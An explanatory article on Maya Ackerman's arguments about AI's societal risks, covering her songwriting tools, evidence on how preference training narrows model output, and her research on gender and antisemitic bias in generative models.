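# Maya Ackerman on the societal risks of AI

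## Who Maya Ackerman is and where she has spoken about AI's risks

Maya Ackerman is a computer scientist who studies and builds generative models, AI systems that produce text, images or music from patterns learned from data. She is an associate professor at Santa Clara University in California and the co-founder and chief executive of WaveAI, a small company that sells songwriting software. In October 2025 she published a book on creativity and AI, and in interviews around its release she argued that AI's problems come mainly from what companies build it to do. She says they build it to answer like an oracle and take over people's work, when it could expand what people can do. She builds on this argument in her claims about cultural sameness, bias, the power of large companies and people's ability to think for themselves.

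### From clustering to songwriting software

Ackerman's doctorate at the University of Waterloo was on the theory of cluster analysis, which sorts data into groups of similar items without predefined labels. She moved to generative AI in 2015. In *Creative Machines* (2025), an episode of Jon Krohn's podcast Super Data Science, she recalled that her department chair was unhappy about the move because she had not been hired for that work. Clustering is a much larger field, and her papers on it still draw more citations.

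Like many people who learned an instrument as children, Ackerman could play other people's music but struggled to write her own. She wanted a program that would suggest tunes for a line of lyrics, and *Algorithmic Songwriting with ALYSIA* (Ackerman and Loker, 2016) described one. (David Loker later co-founded WaveAI with her.) ALYSIA learned from the vocal lines of 24 pop songs. It used random forests, a method that pools the votes of many decision trees, to predict how long each note should last and then its scale degree, based on features such as the strength of the beat, the rarity of the word and the five previous notes. On notes held back from training, the rhythm model matched the original song 86.79% of the time and the melody model 72.28%. Those figures probably overstate the system's accuracy slightly, because Ackerman and Loker split their data by note and not by song, so the test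 notes came from the same 24 songs. They also measure agreement with existing pop music, not the ability to write a good new tune.

The user types in her lyrics and asks for a number of melodies per line. Ackerman and Loker typically asked for 15 to 30 and kept between three and ten. The user also controls how adventurous the melodies are by setting how many times the program draws each note from the same trained model. The model assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the program keeps the outcome it draws most often, breaking ties in favor of the one the model rated more likely. More draws therefore make the melodies more predictable. If the model gives the first degree of the scale a probability of 50%, the third 30% and the fifth 20%, a single draw produces the third degree 30% of the time. With three draws that falls to 21.6%, and with a great many draws the program nearly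 always chooses the first degree.

Two remarks in the paper fit poorly with Ackerman's later position. Ackerman and Loker pointed out that ALYSIA could write entire melodies with no human help if one simply took its first suggestion for each line. The same model could therefore assist a songwriter or replace one, depending on how people used it. They also presented it as a benefit that ALYSIA worked by "eliminating one of the most essential skills traditionally required for songwriting", namely finding a melody. Ackerman now recommends her software for nearly the opposite reason, that it builds skill.

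### LyricStudio and the all-knowing oracle

WaveAI opened in late 2017. LyricStudio, its third product by Ackerman's count, was the one that succeeded. It is her usual example of what she calls a humble creative machine, meaning AI that offers possibilities and leaves the person in charge of the work. Most of the screen is an empty box for writing, and a list on the right suggests lines for when the writer is stuck. The suggestions come from a language model that WaveAI built from scratch for lyrics, and they take account of the writer's topic and style. "It's never about being right," Ackerman told Super Data Science. The writer can use a line, change it or ignore the whole list.

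The chip maker NVIDIA has featured LyricStudio twice. *Sing It, Sister! Maya Ackerman on LyricStudio, an AI-Based Writing Assistant* lists controls for the number of syllables in a line and a "wackiness slider", which sets how far suggestions may stray from the surrounding text, much as ALYSIA's setting did for melodies. LyricStudio's makers use the phrase "computer in the loop" in *LyricStudio*, an entry in NVIDIA's online gallery. The phrase reverses the engineering term "human in the loop", which describes a process run by a machine and supervised by a person.

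Ackerman calls the opposite design the all-knowing oracle, meaning AI that companies design, and users trust, as a source of correct answers. She told Super Data Science that this picture of AI is the biggest issue today. She argues that science fiction taught investors and the public to expect an infallible machine, so companies tune their models to give the safest and most expected answer. In her view, this tuning works for looking up facts but narrows everything else, and users then trust the answers implicitly, even on personal problems. Since no system will ever be perfect, she wants people to keep "a healthy sense of distrust", which she thinks would undo much of the damage from misinformation.

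The argument from imperfection is sound but limited, because the fact that a source can err doesn't establish how much to doubt it. A reference work that is wrong once in a thousand entries deserves far less doubt than one that is wrong once in five. Ackerman does not dismiss accuracy. When Krohn described the extra machinery that developers add to make models calculate and spell correctly, she agreed that it was valuable.

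ChatGPT does not fit neatly on the oracle side of her contrast either. In the same Super Data Science interview, she said that its makers had optimized it for the opposite of creativity, but also that it owes its success to people who really collaborate with it, some of whom report a larger vocabulary and a more varied style. If one product can be an oracle to one user and a partner to another, her two terms describe ways of using AI as much as ways of building it. Design can still influence how people use it, for example by giving a writer an empty page with suggestions at the side, which encourages her to begin, instead of a chat window that returns a finished lyric for her to accept.

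Ackerman sells the kind of product she recommends. In late 2025 LyricStudio had a free version and paid plans from $3 to $10 a month. She also has a stake in where investors put their money. According to the notes for AI-Curious' *The Complicated Intersection of AI and Creativity, w/ Dr. Maya Ackerman* (2025), an interview with the journalist Jeff Wilser, many well-funded tools aim to replace creators, while tools that assist them are short of funds. WaveAI makes tools that assist creators, and the start-up directory Wellfound has listed it as having at most ten employees. These financial interests are a reason to ask for evidence when she describes what such products do for people, but they don't make her wrong. The ALYSIA paper already favored leaving choices to the songwriter a year before the company existed, so she did not invent the principle to sell subscriptions.

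Her boldest claim of that kind is that LyricStudio "makes you into a better pen and paper songwriter", with gains that last after people stop using the software. To support this, she told Super Data Science her impression of how users develop. She also pointed to some signs of commercial success, saying that people at Universal Music use WaveAI's tools and that the musician Curtis King used LyricStudio on an album that reached number one on iTunes. *AI Songwriting Assistant LyricStudio Has Collaborated on More Than a Million Songs* (2022) reports that by August 2022 the program had helped with over a million songs in under two years. This evidence shows that people use LyricStudio, but showing that they learn from it would require comparing what they write unaided before and after using it.

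The nearest evidence comes from a trial of a different program, an AI lyric-writing tool described in *CoLyricist* (2026), with 16 novice and experienced songwriters. Expert reviewers found no significant difference in quality between the two groups' lyrics, and the researchers concluded that the tool narrows the gap in skill. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Everyone also had access to the tool, so the trial examined what novices can produce with help and did not test Ackerman's claim about pen and paper.

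### The book and the Future of Life Institute interview

Wiley published Ackerman's 224-page book *Creative Machines: AI, Art & Us* in October 2025. It combines a history of machine-made art, an account of what generative models can and cannot do, and a proposal for using them to enhance people's creativity. According to the publisher, it also presents a view of AI ethics in which "fixing AI is not enough". In one chapter she argues against the belief that humans are the pinnacle of creativity. In another she makes the business case that products that disempower their users do not scale.

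Most of the podcasts on which she discussed these ideas are for people who make things, such as musicians, product designers and data scientists. But she was also hosted by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that says it works to reduce "global catastrophic and existential risk from powerful technologies". It focuses mainly on AI, but also on biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, runs educational programs and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. Daniel Filan, introducing an episode of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, called FLI one of the oldest organizations concerned with AI as a threat to human existence, and mentioned its open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

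Gus Docker hosts the Institute's weekly podcast. His conversation with Ackerman, Future of Life Institute's *Can Machines Be Truly Creative?* (2025), came out on October 24, 2025, ten days after the book and one day after the AI-Curious interview. It lasts just under 62 minutes. After a one-minute preview, the Future of Life Institute divides it into these chapters:

| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
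|---|---|---|
| Defining Human Creativity | 01:00 | 1:58 |
| Machine and AI Creativity | 02:58 | 3:27 |
| Measuring Subjective Creativity | 06:25 | 3:42 |
| Creativity in Animals | 10:07 | 3:36 |
| Alignment Damages Creativity | 13:43 | 5:26 |
| Creativity is Hallucination | 19:09 | 7:04 |
| Humble Creative Machines | 26:13 | 4:37 |
| Incentives and Replacement | 30:50 | 9:46 |
| Analogies for the Future | 40:36 | 3:21 |
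| Collaborating with AI | 43:57 | 8:23 |
| Reinforcement Learning & Slop | 52:20 | 3:39 |
| AI in Education | 55:59 | 5:52 |

"Incentives and Replacement" is the longest chapter, at nearly ten minutes. No chapter title mentions extinction, loss of control, bias or concentrated power, which is striking given the podcast's purpose, though any of these subjects may have come up under another heading during the hour. The chapter list also doesn't cover all of Ackerman's concerns that week. AI-Curious put bias first among the takeaways in its notes on her interview from the day before.

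A month later, she told Super Data Science that investment funds tend to pick a career and try to automate it. She thinks this fails for two reasons: people stop using an app after one or two tries if it leaves them nothing to do, and the economy would collapse if every firm replaced its workers. If replacement products lose their customers, companies will learn to avoid them. But if the harm appears only when all firms replace their workers, each firm may still profit from doing so, and better advice to product managers will not stop it.

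### Creativity and the two meanings of alignment

According to the show notes, the conversation explored creativity as output that is novel and valuable. This is close to a standard definition; the Open University's *AI and Creativity* uses "novel, surprising, and of value". Both conditions are needed because random noise can be novel and a perfect copy can be valuable. Neither refers to a mind, a feeling or an intention, so evolution counts as creative in the episode, and machines can too. Ackerman defends judging creativity by results. She likes to cite the composer David Cope, who from the 1980s wrote software that composed in the style of Bach. She told Super Data Science that his listeners could not tell its pieces from the real thing. The example is odd for her purpose, because music that passes for Bach certainly has value, but the test leaves its novelty in doubt.

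The definition also doesn't specify who must find the output new. A line of lyrics may be new to the songwriter who receives it but not to other people, if the same program has already given it to thousands of them.

"Alignment Damages Creativity", the title of the fifth chapter, is easy to misread because "alignment" has two meanings in discussions of AI. Ackerman usually means alignment training, which is further training, after a model has learned from its data, to make it behave as its developer or human raters prefer. A model can have more or less of this training. In the Super Data Science interview, she spoke of the "alignment that all these companies are doing" and said that the image generator Midjourney is less aligned than a chatbot, so its images show the prejudices in its data more openly.

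Safety researchers more often use "alignment" to mean the wider problem of making capable AI systems pursue what people intend. The Future of Life Institute uses the word this way in the title of its episode with Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training program for safety researchers. The episode is called *Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework?* and lists deception by models among its topics. Companies use alignment training partly to try to solve this wider problem, but successful training does not guarantee that they have solved it. A chatbot may be polite and decline rude requests while pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. So when Ackerman says that alignment makes models less creative, she is criticizing a training practice, and she can still want AI to do what people intend.

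The Institute belongs to what one may call the catastrophic-risk camp, researchers and advocates who stress that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass harm. Nate Soares made its starkest case on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, arguing that superintelligent AI could kill everyone within our lifetimes and that governments should join together to stop it. The AI-ethics camp stresses existing harms, such as bias, labor exploitation and corporate power. Ackerman shares common ground with that camp through her research on bias. She differs from Soares in believing that people remain far more capable than machines.

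Her views are closer to FLI's than this suggests. In a later episode of the Future of Life Institute podcast, the Institute's Anthony Aguirre argued against a race to replace people and for purpose-built tools under human control, which is close to what Ackerman advocates. His reasons are more pessimistic than hers. When Spencer Greenberg asked him on Clearer Thinking whether superintelligent AI could be safe, he replied, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not."

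## Alignment training and the risk of a more uniform culture

Ackerman fears that AI will make culture more uniform, and she blames the way companies train their models more than the technology itself. In her account, generative AI began as a way to search through unlikely possibilities. Companies then trained it to answer like an oracle, she says, and creators who rely on it now drift towards the average.

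### From searching to answering

She explained the idea of a search to Super Data Science using the example of songwriting. The next line of a lyric could be any of billions, and machines are good at exploring these possibilities and finding ones that are "pretty good, but not very common". Ackerman calls systems that do this divergent and today's chatbots convergent, because the chatbots tend towards the safe, expected answer. She attributes this tendency to their makers' wish to replace search engines. According to the notes to her AI-Curious interview, the result could be a cultural "sea of slop", where slop means mass-produced, low-quality AI output.

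She also thinks the large companies could easily do otherwise. She told Super Data Science that WaveAI worked out how to build for creativity with a team of three, so OpenAI, Microsoft and Google surely could too if they wanted to. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because WaveAI's model only had to suggest lyrics, which can't be incorrect. A general chatbot has to use the same model to answer a question about a drug dose and to write a love song.

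### How preference training narrows a model's choices

A base model, one that has learned from its data but has had no alignment training, assigns a probability p(y) to each possible response y. In preference training, people rate or compare responses, and developers turn these judgments into a reward r(y). They then adjust the model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model's probabilities. The best compromise gives each response a new probability proportional to

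p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, the probabilities hardly move. When it is small, a slight advantage in reward becomes a large advantage in probability.

Suppose a base model offers three lines for a lyric with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and raters find all three equally good. The exponential factor is then the same for each line, so it cancels out and the probabilities don't change. Preference training of this kind doesn't favor the most likely line unless something raises its reward relative to the others.

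*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that familiarity sways raters. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and what they can process easily. If raters do too, the reward contains an extra term, α·log p(y), where α is how much raters care about familiarity. The log p(y) stands for how familiar a text is, since a base model gives high probability to the kind of text that is common in its training data. Because exp(α·log p(y)/β) equals p(y) to the power α/β, the training raises the original probability to the power 1 + α/β.

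If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the three probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If β is a quarter of α, the power is 5 and the first line's share rises to 0.92, even though the raters never thought it was the better line. ALYSIA, Ackerman's early melody program, had a setting that also made its most probable choice more dominant, but the songwriter controlled that setting.

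To look for this bias, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters tended to find the more familiar one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07. Some of this preference may reflect real merit, because a more familiar response can also be clearer. The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula to predict how a given chatbot behaves, because it uses average familiarity per token (a word or piece of a word) and the exponent depends on each developer's β.

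Other researchers point to different causes. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the form of the drift penalty, which they say makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to maximizing average reward. Automatic scoring adds another problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of responses and found that the models developers use as scorers agreed less with people when the responses were about equally good. Under the formula, a scorer that wrongly rates one of two equally good lines higher by β multiplies that line's odds by about 2.7.

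These explanations can all be true at once. They support Ackerman's view that training makes models more predictable, but raters' ordinary tastes and imperfect scoring are enough to cause this, even if companies don't want bland answers.

### How similar the answers are

The largest survey of this sameness is also by Jiang and colleagues. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported in detail. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the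 same one, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

The convergence is real, but much smaller than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures only with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked instead at responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These score about 0.7 because they share a subject and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs of responses to the same request, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

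Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of the original responses to a request for a metaphor involving time used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, though, and a fair test would require data on how often they do so today. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them.

PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes a smaller study that does include people. Researchers gave three verbal creativity tasks to 102 people and 22 language models. The models' answers were more alike than the people's, even when the models came from different companies, so switching to another chatbot would add little variety. The tasks were short, and the result may not carry over to songs or novels.

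### Alignment training and the other causes

Finished chatbots could be similar for other reasons, so testing whether alignment training is the cause requires comparing a model before and after it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. On a poem-writing task, the base model scored 45.4% for diversity. The score fell to 20.8% after training to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. This is the most direct support for Ackerman's claim.

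Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested Olmo 3, another open model family, on 15 tasks and found a more complicated picture. One version, which first learned to imitate reasoning written by just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in that stage and only 4 percentage points more in preference training. Another version, which imitated a broader mix of examples, lost 38% in that stage and a further 23 points in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. Versions trained with only reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, kept 93% on average. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal, and most of the first version's loss came from imitating other AI systems, a cause that Ackerman's account leaves out.

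The training also improved the writing. Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept their variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The judge was also a trained chatbot and may share the raters' preference for the familiar. The drop from 6.9 to 2.6 is homogenization in the strict sense, in which a group of works becomes less varied even where each one is good.

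Shared data is a second cause. Models trained on much the same public text will tend to assign the highest probability to the same lines, and a preference for familiar text then pushes them all towards those lines. Jiang and colleagues do not establish why models produce similar output, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes.

The templates that chatbots use by default to mark who is speaking also contribute. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these templates by themselves make answers more alike, even at settings that make a model's choices more random.

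Uniformity also depends on how many people use the same few models. If two songwriters each take one line from the base model in the example above, the chance that they get the same one is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. After preference training with α equal to β, it is 50%. Training increases the overlap, but most of it was already there because both writers used the same model. A real model can produce far more than three lines, so training could account for a much larger share of the overlap. But a culture that relied on one model without preference training would have this problem too.

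### What happens to people's own work

The last step of Ackerman's argument is about people, so evidence about models can't settle it. In the best-known early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. The result is in their paper's title, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Models have changed greatly since then, and the experiment did not compare models with and without alignment training.

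Padmakumar and He made that comparison in *Does writing with language models reduce content diversity?* (2024). People wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences. Using InstructGPT made the essays more alike, but using GPT-3 did not. This fits Ackerman's claim well, but the added sameness came from the text InstructGPT supplied. The passages people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so there was no sign in this experiment that the model changed how they wrote.

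More recently, *Creative or Uncreative Partner* (Lai and Beaty, 2026) compared working with AI to working with another person. In the study, 68 pairs of people and 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o took turns thinking of unusual uses for objects and writing short stories. The pairs with AI at first seemed more creative, but mainly because GPT-4o wrote more. People's own contributions were less creative with an AI partner than with a human one, and human partners became more effective over time. AI did not make the ideas more varied either.

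This is a warning for anyone who, like Ackerman, hopes that AI partners will make people more creative. It doesn't show that they make people less creative than working alone, as many songwriters do. GPT-4o is also a general chatbot of the kind she criticizes. A tool designed for creative work might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

### Restoring variety by prompting

Ackerman told Super Data Science that developers have to take creativity into account "from the beginning" when they build a model, but the evidence on prompting suggests that this is too strong. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which they call verbalized sampling, is to ask for several responses at once, each with an estimate of its probability. When they repeatedly asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the model kept writing about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves a cold bed behind. With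 the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Across the creative writing tasks, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On the Tulu model after preference training, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, while ordinary prompting kept 23.8%. Much of the variety had evidently survived training but was hard to elicit with ordinary prompts.

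Asking for several answers may matter more than the probability estimates. Human raters scored the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, a plain list of jokes 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. For poems, verbalized sampling had a clearer lead over a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. LyricStudio already uses the simpler approach by offering a list of suggestions.

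But prompting has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to avoid clichés, on fifteen models. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Training can also make prompts less effective. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained models to favor one side of disagreements about values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took that side by default. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to take the other side, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer expressed it. Companies don't usually train on such a one-sided signal, but the result shows that a prompt can only bring out what a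 model can still do after training.

Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that measures applied at prompting time cannot solve the problem alone. But they tested only one such measure, switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning. The Tulu result shows that a better prompt can recover a good deal of variety, so trained models have not lost it for good. Most people, though, type a plain request and take the first answer, so Ackerman's complaint about what companies offer by default largely stands. Companies could cheaply address part of it by adding better instructions to users' prompts.

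### Hallucination and the need for error

As part of her case for more adventurous AI, Ackerman defends hallucination, the usual term for AI output not grounded in fact. She regards it as the same process as imagination. "We are constantly hallucinating," she told Super Data Science, meaning that the brain predicts what it will perceive and that different people perceive the same world differently. Models predict too, and she calls them "imagination engines" that companies restrain with added layers. "For a machine to be creative, we have to let it get things wrong," she said in an interview with the Spanish bank BBVA.

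Ackerman is right that a language model chooses the next word in the same way whether it is producing an invented court case or a fresh metaphor. Nothing in that step separates true from false. Her conclusion doesn't follow, though, because being unusual is different from being wrong. Popular misconceptions are familiar but false, and a strange metaphor isn't false. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. Ordinary prompting kept producing California and Texas, while verbalized sampling produced a much wider range of answers, nearly all of them still correct.

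The MIT Press Reader's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* makes the related objection that creativity depends on evaluating ideas as well as generating them. Ackerman's definition of creativity as novel and valuable output implies this, since someone has to tell the valuable ideas from the merely odd ones. A songwriter can judge a suggested line at a glance, but a person who asks a chatbot for a legal precedent usually can't judge the answer that easily, so the tolerance for error that Ackerman recommends suits songwriting much better than legal research.

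### Keeping the safeguards

Training against false or harmful output doesn't have to reduce variety among good answers. Suppose the base model in the lyric example had also offered a fourth, abusive line. A very low reward would almost eliminate it, while the other three would keep their proportions of 5 to 3 to 2 as long as they received equal rewards. Training also removes some variety that isn't worth keeping, such as wrong answers. On a programming test, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the drop in diversity came from reduced variety among correct answers, and the rest came from losing wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 83% of the drop.

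Researchers have proposed several ways to train for quality without this narrowing. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps rare but good responses as training examples and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Slocum and colleagues change the drift penalty so that developers can control variety separately. They report that their models reflect a wider range of views and solve more hard problems when given repeated attempts. Dierking and colleagues let the developer set how often each perspective should appear, then train for the highest reward within that limit.

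All these methods still need someone to decide which unusual answers are good. If the judges are raters who prefer the familiar, or software trained to imitate them, they will tend to mark down original work along with mistakes.

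## Bias, corporate power and her relation to AI ethics

A model that tends to produce familiar output also tends to reproduce common prejudices. Ackerman has studied one of them, brilliance bias, the belief that exceptional intellectual ability is a male trait. Psychologists have found that girls link brilliance with their own sex at five, but by six or seven they do so less than boys do. Ackerman is close to the AI-ethics camp on bias, but further from it on the power of the companies that make the models.

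### Brilliance bias in GPT-3

Juliana Shihadeh, who was Ackerman's doctoral student, worked with Ackerman and others on *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (2022), which they presented at the IEEE Global Humanitarian Technology Conference. They tested two OpenAI models, the original GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained on human preferences, by asking for stories about people who were brilliant, super smart, a genius or a brainiac. For each trait, each model wrote 400 stories about women and 400 about men, a total of 3,200 per model. The researchers gave GPT-3 openings to continue, such as "Chloe is super smart", using ten women's names and ten men's. They told InstructGPT to write a story about a woman or a man with the trait.

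In one pair of InstructGPT's stories, the male genius is arrogant but solves every problem and invents useful things, while the female genius is beautiful, has many suitors and meets her true love. To see whether such differences were typical, the researchers extracted the adjectives and verbs that described women and men. They gave each word a log-odds score, which is higher when the word is more strongly associated with a group. The method starts from a prior estimate of each word's frequency, so that a few uses of a rare word don't produce an extreme score.

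| Model | Word | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | decided | 4.273 | 0.055 |
| InstructGPT | successful | 0.312 | −0.818 |
| InstructGPT | brilliant | 0.167 | −0.905 |
| InstructGPT | hesitated | −0.771 | 1.239 |
| InstructGPT | smartest | −6.216 | −5.976 |
| GPT-3 | overcome | −0.620 | 0.741 |
| GPT-3 | decided | 0.651 | 0.699 |

Most differences fit the stereotype, but "smartest" leaned slightly towards women, and so did "decided" in GPT-3. The researchers also used six published lists that rate the connotations of words. In both models, men scored higher for power, agency, dominance, energy and pleasantness. Women scored higher only for sentiment, the writer's attitude towards the character.

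The experiment had no stories about people of ordinary intelligence, so one can't tell whether the models played down brilliant women in particular or wrote about all women this way. The comparison between the two models is also shaky, because they received different prompts. Shihadeh and colleagues thought InstructGPT emphasized male invention slightly more, even though OpenAI had trained it to be less offensive. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the 2022 scores don't describe today's chatbots.

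### Genius in pictures

Shihadeh and Ackerman examined the question in image generators in a paper for the 2023 International Conference on Computational Creativity, testing DALL-E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Craiyon. Shihadeh (2023) summarized the results in *Gender Bias and CC*. Men appeared as geniuses more often than women. Women more often had objects around their heads, perhaps to signal that they were thinking. The word "brilliant" produced more women than men with makeup, jewels and smiles, which may partly reflect its other meaning, "shining".

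This time the researchers included a neutral prompt, and Craiyon drew men more often for "person" than for "genius person". Craiyon's main problem was therefore default bias, the tendency to depict a person as a man unless the prompt suggests otherwise. If the researchers had tested only "genius person", they could have mistaken this for brilliance bias.

In *Brilliance Bias in Generative AI*, a dissertation that Ackerman supervised, Shihadeh (2026) found the bias particularly in Midjourney and DALL-E. In one experiment, Shihadeh gave Midjourney a picture of a woman along with a job title such as "Professor". For jobs associated with high intellect, Midjourney consistently made the woman's face more masculine.

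Researchers outside Ackerman's group have found gender bias in newer systems too. Sim, Brigham and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion XL with gender-stereotyped occupations in spring 2024, and more than 75% of the output matched the stereotype (*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*). Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel analyzed 1,344 images that DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produced at two points in time (*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). The bias varied with the prompt and the platform, so a single figure for AI's gender bias would mean little.

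### Bias as a mirror

Ackerman thinks people can learn from these results as well as complain about them. She told Super Data Science that she once typed "Hanukkah" into Midjourney and got a German Christmas tree. She concluded that people in the West associate the two holidays, although they have nothing to do with each other. She said Midjourney's images were "beautifully honest about Western beliefs", more so than any person would be.

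The example comes from a line of research that includes *Depictions of Jews in Large Generative Models* (Ackerman and Brown, 2024). Ackerman recalled in Voice of the People's *Q&A with Dr. Maya Ackerman* that she and Brown had expected some stereotypes but found the results far worse. Whether they asked for a "Jewish person", an "Ashkenazi Jew" or an "American Jew", Midjourney produced nearly the same somber, bearded old man, often in religious dress.

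Ackerman takes the idea of a shared mind, the subject of her 2024 conference paper "The Collective Mind", from the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung. As she put it to Super Data Science, developers took Western data and "created a brain out of it", so anyone can now question a culture's common beliefs directly. Jung, however, held that all people share a collective unconscious, which the University of Melbourne's *Carl Jung’s ideas are finding fresh relevance today* describes as "the legacy of our ancestral history". By contrast, people learn to associate Hanukkah with Christmas from particular cultures. Ackerman's argument works just as well without Jung. "Collective consciousness", the phrase she used in the interview, fits it better and usually refers to the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of the beliefs that members of a society hold in common.

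Other researchers use models to study prejudice. Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman examined fictional biographies of people with Jewish names. According to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?*, the characters that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral identified as most similar to these people included a calculating mafia boss. The Jewish Chronicle quoted Gilead and Gutman's description of such systems as giving access to "the digital imprint of societal discourse". They found that the models linked Jews with competence and privilege but with less warmth.

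A model trained on what people have written is a poor guide to what they believe now, though. Ackerman made this point herself in Santa Clara University's *Can AI Be Sexist?*, where she complained that models repeat racist and sexist ideas "that humanity has moved on from". The Christmas tree may also reflect an imbalance in the training data. If the data held far more pictures of Christmas than of Hanukkah, with similar captions about candles and December holidays, Midjourney could confuse the two even if no photographer ever did. The language of the prompt matters as well. Rinner (2025), reporting on research at the Technical University of Munich, wrote that switching from French to Spanish prompts substantially increased gender bias, although both languages distinguish male and female job titles in the same way. French and Spanish speakers seem unlikely to differ so much in their beliefs.

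Models can also amplify imbalances in their data. Suppose 75% of the physicists in a language model's training text are men, and the model at first reproduces that share. If raters' preference for familiar text squares the probabilities, as in the earlier lyric example, the share of men rises to 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²), or 90%, even if the raters have no view about gender.

Ackerman accepts that models often amplify people's biases. Pratyusha Kalluri, a researcher whose group tested DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, goes further in Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, arguing that these models depict a world more biased than the real one. Sim and colleagues cite a test of an early version of Stable Diffusion in which every image of a flight attendant showed a woman. Such images exaggerate real differences in who does which job, but they might still match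 what people imagine. To show that a model mirrors people's beliefs, researchers would have to ask people what they imagine and compare their answers with the model's output.

### Who is responsible for the harm

The larger disagreement is about responsibility. In 2022 Ackerman told Santa Clara University that her GPT-3 research was not primarily a critique of OpenAI, since "we are forced to train on data created by humans". Researchers in the AI-ethics camp reply that a company that releases a model is responsible for what the model does, wherever the bias came from, because the company chose the data, training and default settings and earns money from the result. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) see no conflict between the two ideas in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, where they write that Stable Diffusion mirrors society's prejudices about attractive faces and call the result structural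 harm.

The AI-ethics camp has the stronger argument here. Developers need human data, but they can select it and change what a model does with it. Ackerman's own example shows this, because Midjourney fixed the Hanukkah images after she published them.

She also holds the companies responsible. In 2022 her students planned a "brilliance equalizer", a layer of software to counter the bias. By August 2025 her tone was much sharper. She told Voice of the People that praise of Hitler by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was "not accidental" but a new form of hate speech. She was then helping to start a project to collect examples of antisemitic output and develop technical remedies.

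Technical remedies for bias have a mixed record. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) judged them insufficient and called on policymakers to support research into how biased output harms people. According to Brookings, users found in early 2024 that Google's Gemini was drawing racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had evidently increased diversity without accounting for the historical context of the prompt. The AI-Curious notes on Ackerman's interview similarly say that "representation fixes are not enough without cultural understanding".

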